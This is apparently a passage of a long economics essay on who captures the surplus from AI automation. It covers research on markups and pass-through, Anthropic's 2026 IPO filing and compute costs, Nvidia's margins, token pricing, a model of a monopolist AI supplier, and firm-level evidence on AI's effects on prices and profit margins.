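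Indian consumers may have gained more later. New products accounted for about a quarter of the growth in manufacturing output during the period, and firms whose markups rose more were more likely to introduce them. De Loecker and colleagues suggest that the extra profit may have paid for developing these products. Firms may also have improved the quality of existing ones. But the study uses factory-gate prices, so shops may have kept part of even the manufacturers' small price cuts.

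### Chinese competition and US prices

American manufacturers faced the opposite situation when imports from China grew. Their own costs changed little, but they had to compete with much cheaper producers. *What Are the Price Effects of Trade?* (Jaravel and Sager, 2019) used the price records behind the US consumer price index and found that consumer prices for a type of product fell by 1.91% when China's share of its US market rose by one percentage point.

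Prices and imports can move together for other reasons. Electronics, for instance, were becoming cheaper anyway, and China happened to be good at making them. Jaravel and Sager therefore used two sources of variation that are less likely to depend on US conditions. The first was Congress's decision in 2000 to remove the threat of higher tariffs on Chinese goods, which mattered more for some products than for others. The second was the growth of Chinese sales in eight other rich countries. They estimated a fall in prices of 2.23% using the first and 1.44% using the second. French prices for the same products did not react to Congress's decision, which supports the view that the decision caused the fall in US prices.

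Products made in the US account for between 44% and 85% of the fall in prices, depending on the calculation. Lower wages can't explain this, because pay would have had to fall by about 20% for each additional percentage point of Chinese imports. Companies instead accepted lower markups, which fell by about 1.75% among publicly listed companies. Prices fell more in industries where a few US producers had dominated, since those producers had more profit to lose.

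The Indian and American results are compatible because they measure responses to different events. A firm whose own costs fall can choose how much of the saving to pass on to customers, but a firm whose new rival has lower costs must cut its price or lose customers. In the four-firm example, if a fifth seller with a cost of 20 enters while the other four still have costs of 40, the price falls from 52 to 46.7 and the four firms' margin on each unit falls from 12 to 6.7. Indian firms got cheaper inputs and faced more competition at the same time, and the competition did more to lower prices.

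Savings from automation are therefore likely to reach customers sooner if they help new firms enter than if they only lower existing firms' costs. The Indian tariff cuts are particularly relevant to AI because they made inputs cheaper for whole industries, and firms still kept much of the saving.

Chinese imports lowered prices for consumers but displaced some workers. Jaravel and Sager estimate that consumers gained about $411,000 for each job displaced, roughly ten times a year's pay. Prices fell much more for products bought mostly by people without college degrees. In principle, consumers could have compensated the workers who lost their jobs and still been better off, but lower prices alone do not provide that compensation.

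### Have US markups risen since 1980?

If firms across the economy were keeping a growing part of their cost savings, average markups should have risen. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) reported that the average markup of companies listed on US stock markets rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. The median stayed the same. The average rose because the highest markups increased and sales moved towards firms that already had high markups.

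Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) tried to reproduce this result from *The Rise of Market Power* and found that the original code had dropped 27% of the observations, which the article didn't mention. Most of these came from companies that didn't report selling and administrative expenses separately, which US accounting rules don't require. Ford, Delta and UPS were among the companies affected. The markup calculation doesn't use those expenses. The dropped observations tended to have lower markups than the rest, and the gap grew over time.

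With these observations restored, the average markup still reaches about 1.6 by 2016, but almost all of the increase comes from finance and insurance, and much of it comes in the last few years. The method works badly for those industries because the data count a lender's interest income as revenue but usually leave out the interest it pays. By this measure, the price charged by the mortgage company Fannie Mae went from 267% above its cost in 2011 to 2,130% above in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average markup rises only from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35.

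The original researchers replied that outliers (extreme observations) in the pharmaceutical industry caused the difference. Benkard and colleagues then removed that industry entirely, and their results changed little. Unless someone finds another fault in the larger sample, their version is more convincing because it follows the method that the original article described.

Both sides agree that sales have shifted towards firms with high markups, but they disagree about whether markups rose within firms. In the original study, rising markups at individual firms explained about a third of the overall increase. In the corrected data excluding finance, markups within firms fell on average, but the shift in sales more than offset this decline. In a later review, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, De Loecker and Eeckhout still conclude that markups have risen since 1980, largely because of that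 shift.

Even a correctly measured markup isn't all profit, because it must also cover fixed costs such as research, advertising and software. A firm with a markup of 1.61 and no fixed costs would make a profit of 38% of revenue, far more than most companies earn.

Automation makes the two harder to tell apart. Suppose a firm sells a service for $100, spends $80 on direct costs and $10 on overheads, and earns $10. It then replaces $30 of direct labor with $30 of software, which it records as an overhead. The ratio of price to direct cost rises from 1.25 to 2, but the firm still earns $10 and its customers pay the same price. A method that relies on direct costs could therefore show a large rise in the markup.

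## How much of the gain do the sellers of chips and AI models take?

A firm that replaces $30 of labor with $30 of software gains nothing, and neither do its customers. If the software costs its seller only $10 to supply, the seller gets the whole $20 surplus. With AI, several sellers share that surplus. A model developer such as Anthropic rents computing power from cloud providers such as Amazon and Google. The cloud providers' data centers use chips, many of them from Nvidia, and the chips need memory from companies such as Micron.

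In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia kept about two thirds of its revenue as operating profit, while Anthropic made a small operating loss.

### Following a dollar from the user to the chip maker

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to go public, gave outsiders their first detailed look at a leading AI developer's accounts. An amendment a week later added third-quarter results. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $17.0 billion that quarter and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

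Anthropic spent most of its third-quarter revenue on computing power. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that revenue was 1.72 times the cost of computing and infrastructure, so about 58 cents of each dollar went to computing, both to develop new models and to serve customers. That was up from 48 cents in the second quarter because Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice, at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts. Another 12 cents went to what appears to be a one-time charge of $2.0 billion for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares. Staff and everything else took about 33 cents, which left a loss of 3 cents.

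Anthropic prefers an adjusted figure. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's operating margin was 15% before the donation charge and the shares it gives staff as pay. But paying staff in shares costs the owners something, so if the donations don't recur, the true margin lies between the adjusted and unadjusted figures.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was further from making a profit. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives figures from OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which became public through the press rather than a filing. OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and costs of $34 billion. It paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power, which was more than it received from all its customers.

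The cloud providers' profit on AI is the hardest to find, because they don't report it separately from their other services. Amazon's accounts for 2024 show that its cloud division as a whole kept 37% of its revenue as operating profit. The cloud providers also earn money by selling other companies' AI models. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that over 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the filing doesn't show how much Anthropic pays each of them.

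Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, with a gross margin of 74.8%. Its operating profit was $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue, more than twice Intel's operating margin in 2000. Operating profit already excludes the current cost of designing new chips, so the need to recover that cost can't explain it. Part of the profit may be a reward for risks taken in earlier years, but much of it is probably rent.

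The table combines these margins to follow one dollar through the chain. It also uses an estimate from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) that chips and other equipment make up about 80% of the cost of a data center.

| Stage | Receives | Keeps as operating profit | Margin used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | 100 cents | −3 cents | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 |
| Cloud provider | 58 cents | 21 cents | Amazon's cloud division, 2024 |
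| Chip maker | 29 cents | 20 cents | Nvidia, quarter to October 2026 |

The remaining 62 cents cover costs such as staff, buildings and the manufacture of the chips. The last row is too high for Anthropic itself, because the calculation leaves out running costs such as electricity and treats all equipment as Nvidia's. Anthropic has, for example, signed five-year leases for $161 billion of equipment from Broadcom. When a cloud provider designs its own chips, it can keep some of the profit that Nvidia would have made.

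Some of Nvidia's profit may be moving to its suppliers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the next quarter. Higher memory prices would lower that margin, and investors were expecting very large profits at Micron, which makes memory chips.

The table also leaves out timing. Nvidia gets paid when it delivers a chip, but the buyer earns the money back over several years, if at all. In one quarter Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-center products, more than six times Anthropic's revenue. The buyers paid for much of this with money from investors or with profits from older businesses such as advertising and online shopping. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. That was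 more than twice what its customers had paid it in the first nine months of the year.

Much of Nvidia's profit is therefore an advance on savings that investors expect AI-using firms to make later, rather than a share of what those firms have already saved. If those savings turn out to be small, the investors will lose money, but Nvidia won't have to pay anything back.

### Profit growth in the autumn of 2026

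Profits are similarly concentrated among listed companies. *A golden age of corporate profits* (Phillips, 2026) reports that analysts expected third-quarter earnings per share in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, to be about 29% higher than a year earlier. Goldman Sachs expected companies that supply AI infrastructure to provide more than half of that growth, and Micron and Nvidia alone to provide more than a third. Those two companies would then account for about 10 of the 29 percentage points.

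This forecast was made in mid-October, when the reporting season had barely started. Nvidia's results in November were in line with it, with operating profit more than double the $36.0 billion of a year earlier.

The second quarter looked even better, with earnings up 50%, but part of that growth came from revaluing shares. Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic. When investors valued Anthropic more highly, Amazon recorded the increase in its stake's value as profit, which added more than $50 billion to its result. This gain did not come from customers, and Amazon could turn it into cash only by selling shares.

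The same increase in value gave Anthropic a large loss on paper. Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104.0 billion, of which Strauss and O'Reilly attribute $94.3 billion to convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) and similar contracts. As the company became more valuable, so did the shares it owed these lenders, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. The operating loss for the period was $1.3 billion.

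Operating profit leaves out both effects, so it is the better measure of what AI suppliers earn now. Gains on stakes reflect what investors think the developers will earn. If investors are right, Amazon's owners will eventually receive part of the surplus from automation through the company's stake in Anthropic, but adding Amazon's gain today to Anthropic's later profits would count the same profits twice.

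### Why AI bills rise while prices fall

The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen very fast. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 for each million tokens the model read and $60 for each million it wrote. In July 2024 it released a small model, GPT-4o mini, at 15 cents and 60 cents. GPT-4o mini scored 82% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 86% for GPT-4. For a user who needed only GPT-4o mini's level of capability, the price had fallen by about 99% in 16 months.

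Most firms don't keep buying the same level, though, and the price of the best models has fallen more slowly. In November 2025 Anthropic cut the price of Opus, then its most capable line, from $15 to $5 per million tokens read and from $75 to $25 per million written. The amended filing allows a rough estimate for 2026. Nolan reports that lower prices on new versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so the average cut was around 3.4%. At that pace, prices would fall by about 13% a year. (This understates the customers' gain, since the new versions may also be better.)

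A firm's bill also depends on how much it uses:

AI bill = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

Firms use far more tokens per task when they move from asking a chatbot questions to giving work to agents. A question and its answer may take 2,000 tokens. An agent works in steps, and at each step the model normally has to process everything that came before. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes 2,000 at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 20,000 at the tenth, or 110,000 altogether. With 100 steps, the total is 10.1 million, about 92 times as many tokens for ten times as many steps. Developers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, which lowers the bill, but it still grows faster than the number of steps.

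Suppose the tax firm from the first section paid $10 per million tokens and asked questions that used 2,000 tokens each, so each question cost 2 cents. The price then halves to $5, but the firm starts handing each return to an agent that uses 500,000 tokens, which costs $2.50 per return. Its staff may complain that AI has become expensive, even though the price per token fell.

Tokens that a model writes also cost more than tokens it reads, because it can process a whole prompt at once but has to produce its answer one token at a time. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) notes that Opus costs five times as much per token written as per token read. Models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer therefore cost more to use, even if the answer is short.

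According to Anthropic's filing, its net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, which normally means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year before. If prices fell over that year, their usage rose more than ninefold. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, up from 950 a year earlier. According to Sacra, these customers spent $26.1 billion, an average of about $2.2 million each.

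Many corporate buyers are unhappy with the cost of AI. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described corporate "sticker shock" in June and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling concern over costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%.

AI suppliers take only the part of the bill that exceeds the cost of providing the AI, so a larger bill doesn't by itself mean that they take a larger share of the surplus. If the agent's $2.50 of tokens require $2.40 of computing, the developer gets 10 cents, and it matters more how much of the $2.40 is profit for the cloud provider and the chip maker.

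### Do developers sell AI below cost?

PitchBook argues that the lowest prices on the market are below the cost of serving customers and that lenders are paying the difference. If so, investors are subsidizing the firms that use AI and those firms' customers, and the subsidy will end when the money runs out.

For Anthropic as a whole, the accounts contradict this. Its third-quarter revenue exceeded the cost of all its computing power by 72%, even including the power used to develop new models. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), written before the accounts became public, estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. Computing took 48% of revenue that quarter, so the estimate looks reasonable or slightly low, depending on how much Anthropic pays the cloud marketplaces. The company has also used little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic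 Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

A developer can lose money on some products even if its average margin is positive. A subscriber who pays a fixed monthly price and runs agents all day may well cost more to serve than the subscription brings in, and free users pay no fees. Some of Anthropic's competitors may also be selling at a loss to gain customers. OpenAI's operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 doesn't show whether it sold at a loss, because its costs included research and the development of new models, which can cause an overall loss even if a developer earns a margin on every token.

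The answer also depends on which cost we compare with the price. Strauss and O'Reilly liken Anthropic to an airline because it contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and has to pay even for what it doesn't use, as an airline pays for a plane with empty seats. When capacity is idle, serving another customer costs almost nothing extra, so a low price can be profitable at the margin and still not cover the contracts. When capacity is short, as it was in the third quarter, the developer has to rent expensive computing power at short notice to serve another customer.

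Rijo puts Anthropic's total commitments at $895.4 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure, including $121.3 billion to Google's cloud business. If developers have ordered too much capacity, they'll have reason to cut prices to fill it, and users will gain at investors' expense. If demand outgrows the capacity, prices may rise. Readers can't tell from the filing which is more likely, because it omits the number of tokens sold and the cost of each. Strauss and O'Reilly want US regulators to require AI companies to disclose those figures, as energy companies already must for the oil and gas they produce.

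### Athey and Scott Morton's model of a powerful AI supplier

A period of cheap AI could leave some workers worse off later if suppliers raise their prices once firms have reorganized around the technology. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*. In their model, a country imports its AI, so the fees go abroad. The country has two sectors that sell only at home, and firms choose between AI and the old method.

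A firm that adopts AI has a lower cost per unit and needs fewer workers of a certain kind. The displaced workers look for jobs in the rest of the economy, where each additional worker adds less to output than the one before, so their wages fall. Athey and Scott Morton contrast this with "Dutch disease", in which a booming sector, such as gas production, makes workers scarce by drawing them away from other sectors. AI that replaces labor instead pushes workers out of the sector that becomes more productive.

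The supplier can charge in two ways. A usage fee, such as a price per token, raises the marginal cost of the firms that use AI, and they pass some of the increase on in their prices. An access fee is a fixed sum for the right to use the system. It doesn't affect marginal cost but makes entry harder for new firms, so customers have fewer firms to choose from. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage fees and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

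The usage fee has a ceiling, since firms can go back to employing people. Suppose AI replaces staff who cost the tax firm $50 per return. If the workers can now find only jobs paying 20% less, the firm could hire them back for $40, so the supplier can't charge more than $40 per return. Athey and Scott Morton call this limit the adoption frontier. They find that a monopolist typically sets its price at the frontier, where firms are just willing to keep using AI.

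They also find that if a government caps one fee, the supplier recovers some of the loss by raising the other. The earlier four-firm example can illustrate this, although it is simpler than their model. AI lowers each firm's marginal cost from 40 to 20, and each has a fixed cost of 144. Suppose the supplier wants to keep all four firms in business.

| | No cap on the usage fee | Usage fee capped at 10 |
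|---|---|---|
| Usage fee per unit | 20 | 10 |
| Access fee per firm | 0 | 52 |
| Price customers pay | 52 | 44 |
| Supplier's total income from fees | 960 | 768 |

Without a cap, the supplier takes the entire saving, and customers pay 52, as they did before AI. The cap lowers what customers pay to 44 and would leave each firm a profit of 52, but the supplier collects that profit as an access fee. The supplier could earn more by raising the fee to 162, which only three firms could afford. The price to customers would then be 47.50, and they would lose almost half of what they had gained from the cap.

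The "double harm" to displaced workers is a lower wage followed by a rise in prices. For example, a worker who earned $30 an hour preparing tax returns loses her job when AI becomes available at a low price, and finds another at $24. Prices in general fall by 5%, so her pay buys about 16% less than before. Then the supplier raises its fees, and firms pass on enough of the increase to bring prices back to 1% below their original level. AI is still slightly cheaper than hiring, so she doesn't get her old job back, and her pay now buys 19% less than it did at the start. A monopolist keeps its fee just below the level at which firms would hire people again.

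Double harm occurs only under certain conditions. In an earlier version of the model, in which the country trades two goods, it depends on how the price of AI changes each sector's mix of skilled and unskilled labor. The model also fits most countries, which import their AI, better than it fits the United States, where many of the fees go to American shareholders, who pay American taxes.

More importantly, the economic model assumes that the supplier can choose its price. A developer that loses money on its operations while cutting its prices has little power to do so. Nvidia comes much closer, and its margin has the same effect as a usage fee because more expensive chips raise the cost of supplying every token. Restraining developers' fees, which later sections discuss, would not reduce that part of the cost.

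### Competition from open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine how it works, so any company with enough computing power can run it. Demirer and colleagues find that these models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones, which suggests that developers have much less pricing power than Athey and Scott Morton's monopolist.

Arrow's inventor could charge no more than the saving over the next best method. For a closed model, the next best method is increasingly an open model. If a closed model saves the tax firm $20 per return before fees and an open one saves $17, the closed model's developer can charge at most $3 more per return than the firm would pay to run the open model. Companies that host open models compete with each other, so that price should stay near the cost of computing.

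So far this hasn't stopped firms from paying for the closed models. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter even though cheaper models were available. Its customers may consider the difference in quality worth the money, particularly in programming, where one mistake can take hours to fix. Or they may not have tested the alternatives yet. The price cuts in the same quarter suggest competition has some effect.

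Open models need chips too, and Nvidia gains from every model that runs on its chips. If open models make AI cheaper and so lead firms to use more of it, demand for computing power may rise. That may be one reason Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. In Teece's terms, chips are a complementary asset. Free models could reduce model developers' profits while adding to Nvidia's, until competition from other chip designers lowers its margin.

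Open models might protect displaced workers from later fee increases, because they limit how far a supplier can raise its fees. They don't prevent the job losses, because a cheap model replaces staff just as well as an expensive one.

### What users gain from free chatbots

Some of the gain goes to people who pay nothing. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated what free and cheap AI tools are worth to Americans by asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98 a month, or roughly $97 billion for 2024 across about 82 million adult users. Collis and Brynjolfsson compared this with the about $7 billion in US revenue that the leading suppliers earned from such products that year.

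If these figures are roughly right, users received far more than the suppliers did, which resembles Nordhaus's finding for innovations in general. Suppliers can't easily collect the $98, because it is the value of having any such tool. If one company charges a monthly fee for its chatbot, users can switch to another for nothing, so no single company can charge close to the full amount.

The estimate is uncertain because people's answers to such questions vary widely and may not match what they would do with real money at stake. It also overlaps with the surplus from business automation. Someone may value the chatbot because it halves the time they spend on a work report, and their employer may count the same hours as a saving.

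Free use may not last in its present form either. Each answer uses computing power, which investors and paying customers now fund. Suppliers could recover the cost by showing advertisements or by reserving the better models for subscribers. Users would then keep less of the gain, unless computing becomes cheap enough for a good free service to pay for itself.

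## Do firms that use AI earn more or charge less?

There is no surplus to divide until AI saves a firm money, and at the end of 2025 most executives had seen little or no saving. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, most often to write text. But more than 90% of the executives said AI had not changed how many people they employed over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not changed sales per employee, the survey's definition of productivity.

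The average productivity gain was 0.29% over the three years. That would lower the tax firm's cost per return from $80 to about $79.77, rather than $60. Most firms reported no effect, and the 11% that reported one had an average gain of about 2.6%. Both figures are rough because the executives chose between broad ranges, and the researchers counted every gain below 5% as 2.5% and every larger one as 7.5%.

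The same executives expected much more from the next three years, with productivity rising 1.4% and employment falling 0.7%. They have predicted their own sales and hiring well in the past, but only a year ahead and when they didn't have to account for a new technology.

### Why estimates of the saving differ

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives, mostly finance chiefs at US companies. On average, the executives said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but their estimates of how much AI had changed their revenue and employment imply a gain of only 0.6%.

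An employee who writes a report in half the time seems more productive to a manager, but the firm gains nothing until it sells more or spends less. Baslandze and colleagues think the extra revenue will come later, and the executives' forecasts for 2026 are consistent with this. Managers may also be overestimating how much AI helps their staff.

The lower figure isn't a reliable measure of the saving either, because revenue depends on prices. Suppose the tax firm's staff complete 25% more returns and competition forces the firm to cut its price by 20%. Revenue per worker stays the same, even though clients have gained a lot. If the firm instead raises its price by 5% and loses no clients, revenue per worker rises by 5% without any saving. Baslandze and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may include changes in markups.

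Few of these companies bought AI mainly to cut costs. On a scale from 0 (not a motive) to 4 (extremely important), they rated more efficient production at 2.9, lower labor costs at 2.0 and other cost savings at 1.8. They reported little effect on costs so far. The median company planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, less than 0.1% of median revenue, so a large saving would have been surprising.

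Studies of firms' results, rather than executives' opinions, disagree about how much AI raises productivity. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, estimate that AI raised labor productivity at European firms by about 4% without reducing employment in the short run. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, find no overall difference in productivity between users and non-users among about 6,000 firms in December 2025, although users in the technology sector did better. In the US, productivity has grown unusually fast since late 2022. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that it grew faster in industries that use more AI, but that AI use explains little of the overall acceleration.

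None of this research covers the second half of 2026. Savings may have grown since the research was done, but firms' rapidly rising spending on Anthropic's models doesn't prove it.

### Profit margins at listed companies

If AI-using firms keep their savings, their margins should rise compared with those of similar firms that don't use AI. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, tested this using transcripts of listed companies' earnings calls. They used a language model to classify whether passages about AI described actual use or investment, or only talk. They counted a company as an adopter once it had described such activity in two consecutive quarters. They then paired 1,296 adopters with companies that had never adopted AI but were in the same broad sector and had similar size, growth and margins.

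Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, adopting AI seems to have reduced companies' revenue growth by about 1.8 percentage points a year relative to comparable companies, with no clear change in employment or margins. After the release, adopters' EBITDA margins were about 2.2 percentage points higher, and their employment grew 0.7 points a year more slowly. For a company with revenue of $1 billion, the higher margin would mean an extra $22 million a year in EBITDA. A company with 10,000 employees would add about 70 fewer people a year.

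The employment result is fairly solid, but the margin result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to about 4.5 points. Rice and Guerrini also note that adopters' margins were already diverging from those of the firms they were paired with before they adopted AI. A company that is restructuring may both raise its margin and buy AI, in which case the estimate would wrongly attribute the gain from restructuring to AI. Over 2010 to 2025 as a whole, they find no clear effect on margins.

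Slower hiring also saves too little to explain a 2.2-point rise. After three years, an adopter would have about 2% fewer employees than it otherwise would. If pay is a quarter of its revenue, that saves about half a percentage point of revenue. The rest would have to come from other savings, higher prices or sales, or chance.

Some adopters probably sell AI as well as use it. Technology companies mention AI far more often than other companies do, and many of the calls describe new AI products for customers. A software company that charges extra for an AI assistant may earn a higher margin without having automated any of its own work. Excluding US technology companies makes the effect on employment smaller, but it is still significant. Rice and Guerrini don't report the same check for margins.

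The consultancy BCG compared sectors instead of companies and found no link between a sector's potential for automation and its profit margin. That could mean there were no savings yet, or that competition had already forced companies to pass them on to customers. A sector's potential for automation also doesn't show how much AI its companies actually use. BCG advises companies on AI, so it benefits commercially if they believe they need help profiting from it.

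### Prices and margins at the same Italian firms

*The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (Ropele and Tagliabracci, 2026) has data on both prices and margins for the same firms. It links a Bank of Italy survey of firms with at least 50 employees to the firms' accounts. In the third quarter of 2024, 11% of the surveyed firms said they were using AI. The study compares how these firms and the others changed after 2022, allowing for trends in each sector and region.

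Adopters' EBITDA as a share of sales rose by 2.0 percentage points, and their value added per employee rose by 5.2%. The prices that firms said they charged in 2023 and 2024 did not change significantly, and neither did total employment or labor cost per employee.

If we take the results at face value, owners kept the gain. If the whole rise in the margin came from lower costs, the saving was about 2% of sales. If firms had passed all of it on to customers, prices would have been about 2% lower after two years. The survey would probably have detected a difference that large, though it could have missed a smaller one.

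Some of the 2 points may have paid for equipment and software, which EBITDA doesn't deduct. Return on sales, which normally reflects that cost, did not rise significantly. Return on assets did, by 0.5 points, so owners probably gained something, but perhaps less than the EBITDA figure suggests.

The study may not measure the effect of what most people now call AI. Its survey question gave cloud computing and robotics as examples of AI, so a factory that had used robots for years could count as an adopter. Firms that were using AI by 2024 may also have been better managed, in which case they would have done well after 2022 anyway.

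Customers may get a share later. Adopters expected to raise their prices over the next 12 months by 0.4 percentage points less than they would have without AI, partly because they expected less pressure from labor and input costs. This fits a transition period in which margins rise before prices respond, but the evidence is firms' forecasts of their own prices rather than actual price changes.

In contrast, Ferrando and colleagues found that the 7% of euro area firms that use AI heavily expected their prices to rise about 0.85 percentage points more over the next year than non-users did. Lighter users expected roughly the same increases as non-users. Heavy users may be recovering the cost of AI, selling better products or gaining market power. But the study compares different firms at a single date, so fast growth could explain both a firm's heavy AI use and its ability to raise prices. The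 Italian study is better evidence on the effect of adoption because it compares each firm with its own past.

### Prices in the industries that use the most AI

Actual prices are better evidence than surveys of expected prices. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) uses the official accounts of 61 US industries to compare the quarter that used AI most with the rest, before and after the start of 2022. Highfill and Samuels work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates US GDP. In 2022 and 2023, prices in the AI-intensive industries grew about 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly than expected from past differences between the two groups.

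The study breaks down each industry's price growth with an accounting rule:

growth in output price = sum of (input's share of revenue × growth in input's price) − growth in productivity

The inputs are labor, capital, and purchases of energy, materials and services. Suppose labor costs are 60% of an industry's revenue and capital costs are the other 40%. Wages rise by 5%, which adds 3 points to price growth, and productivity rises by 2%, which subtracts 2 points. If the price of capital stays the same, the output price rises by 1%.

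The shares must add up to total revenue, so capital's share includes profit. If firms in the example keep the productivity gain and raise their price by 3% instead of 1%, the accounts record the extra 2 points as a higher price of capital. The recorded price of capital therefore reflects pass-through, mixed with everything else that changes the return on capital.

The table below applies the rule to the study's averages. It shows how much each item's contribution to yearly price growth changed from 1997–2021 to 2022–23, in percentage points. The last column uses unrounded figures.

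| | AI-intensive industries | Other industries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, including profit | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Labor | −0.1 | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| Energy, materials and services | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Productivity | −1.2 | +0.9 | −2.2 |
| Output price | +1.1 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

(A negative number in the productivity row means that productivity grew faster and held prices down.)

The last column looks like a division of the gains from AI. Higher productivity and lower labor costs made 3.3 points available. Customers received 2.3 of them through slower price growth, and owners of capital received 1.0, though that figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

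The other two columns make this reading doubtful. Price growth in AI-intensive industries rose from 1.2% a year to 2.3%, while in the other industries it rose from 2.2% to 5.6%. Worsening labor costs and productivity in the industries that used less AI account for 1.9 points of the resulting 3.3-point gap, and AI can hardly have caused that worsening.

The aftermath of the pandemic is a more likely cause. Restaurants, shops and warehouses had trouble finding staff in 2022 and had to raise pay. Before 2022, the AI-intensive industries spent about 9% of their revenue on workers without a college degree, half the share the other industries spent, so higher pay for these workers affected them less. Most of the labor gap in the table comes from this group of workers.

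The dates are also a problem, because ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of 2022, so only one of the two years could show an effect of generative AI. Older kinds of AI were already in use, but it isn't clear why they would suddenly slow price growth in 2022. When Highfill and Samuels selected the industries by their AI use in 2018 instead, they found almost the same gap. One would expect this if industries that use more AI also differ from the rest in some lasting way.

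They also report that in 2022 and 2023, labor's share of revenue in AI-intensive industries fell by 1.1 percentage points a year relative to other industries, while capital's share rose by 0.8 and that of materials by 0.5. The shift towards capital could mean that firms were replacing workers with software or that they were making more profit per sale. The researchers couldn't tell which kind of capital gained. When they compared the levels of the shares instead of the yearly changes, they found no significant difference.

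Highfill and Samuels don't claim that AI caused any of these changes. The averages give every industry the same weight, and only 11 of the 61 count as AI-intensive, so a few unusual industries could strongly affect the averages.

### Do new firms bring prices down?

In the example with four firms, a fifth firm's entry lowered the price further after all four had adopted the new method. There are some signs that new firms are entering markets in the US. The Asia Business Daily's *AI May Boost Consumer Benefits Through Increased Entrepreneurship and Competition* describes a paper by the economist Jose Carreño of Oregon State University. Carreño measured how much AI could affect the occupations in each industry and compared this with official data on new businesses and producer prices. In 2025, start-up activity in the sectors most exposed to AI grew about 9 percentage points more than pre-pandemic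 trends would predict. The increase included incorporated businesses that planned to hire staff, not only freelancers.

Prices in these sectors have also risen more slowly than in others. Prices in the two groups had moved together before the pandemic and began to diverge around 2021. Supply-chain problems explain part of the gap, but the gap didn't close when those problems eased, and it widened again in 2025.

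Carreño's argument has stronger evidence for its claim about entry than for its other half. In *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, Gallacher (2026) also finds that business applications grew more in sectors exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release. The effect appeared tentatively in early 2023, faded by early 2024, then returned and grew until at least March 2026. That timing fits the spread of better AI models more closely than the recovery from the pandemic, though Gallacher can't rule out other trends in these sectors. A business application is only a plan, and many applicants never win a customer from an established firm.

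The price gap opened more than a year before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't have started it. The gap widened in 2025, and AI could have caused that, because many more firms were using it by then and new firms had had time to set up. That year deserves more attention than 2022 and 2023, but separating AI's effect from other influences is still difficult.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (Abo-Zaid, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It uses an index of AI patents, investment, equipment and data centers to estimate that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to US inflation between 2007 and 2025. In a separate comparison of industries, producer prices after late 2022 rose about 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year faster in industries exposed to AI than in others.

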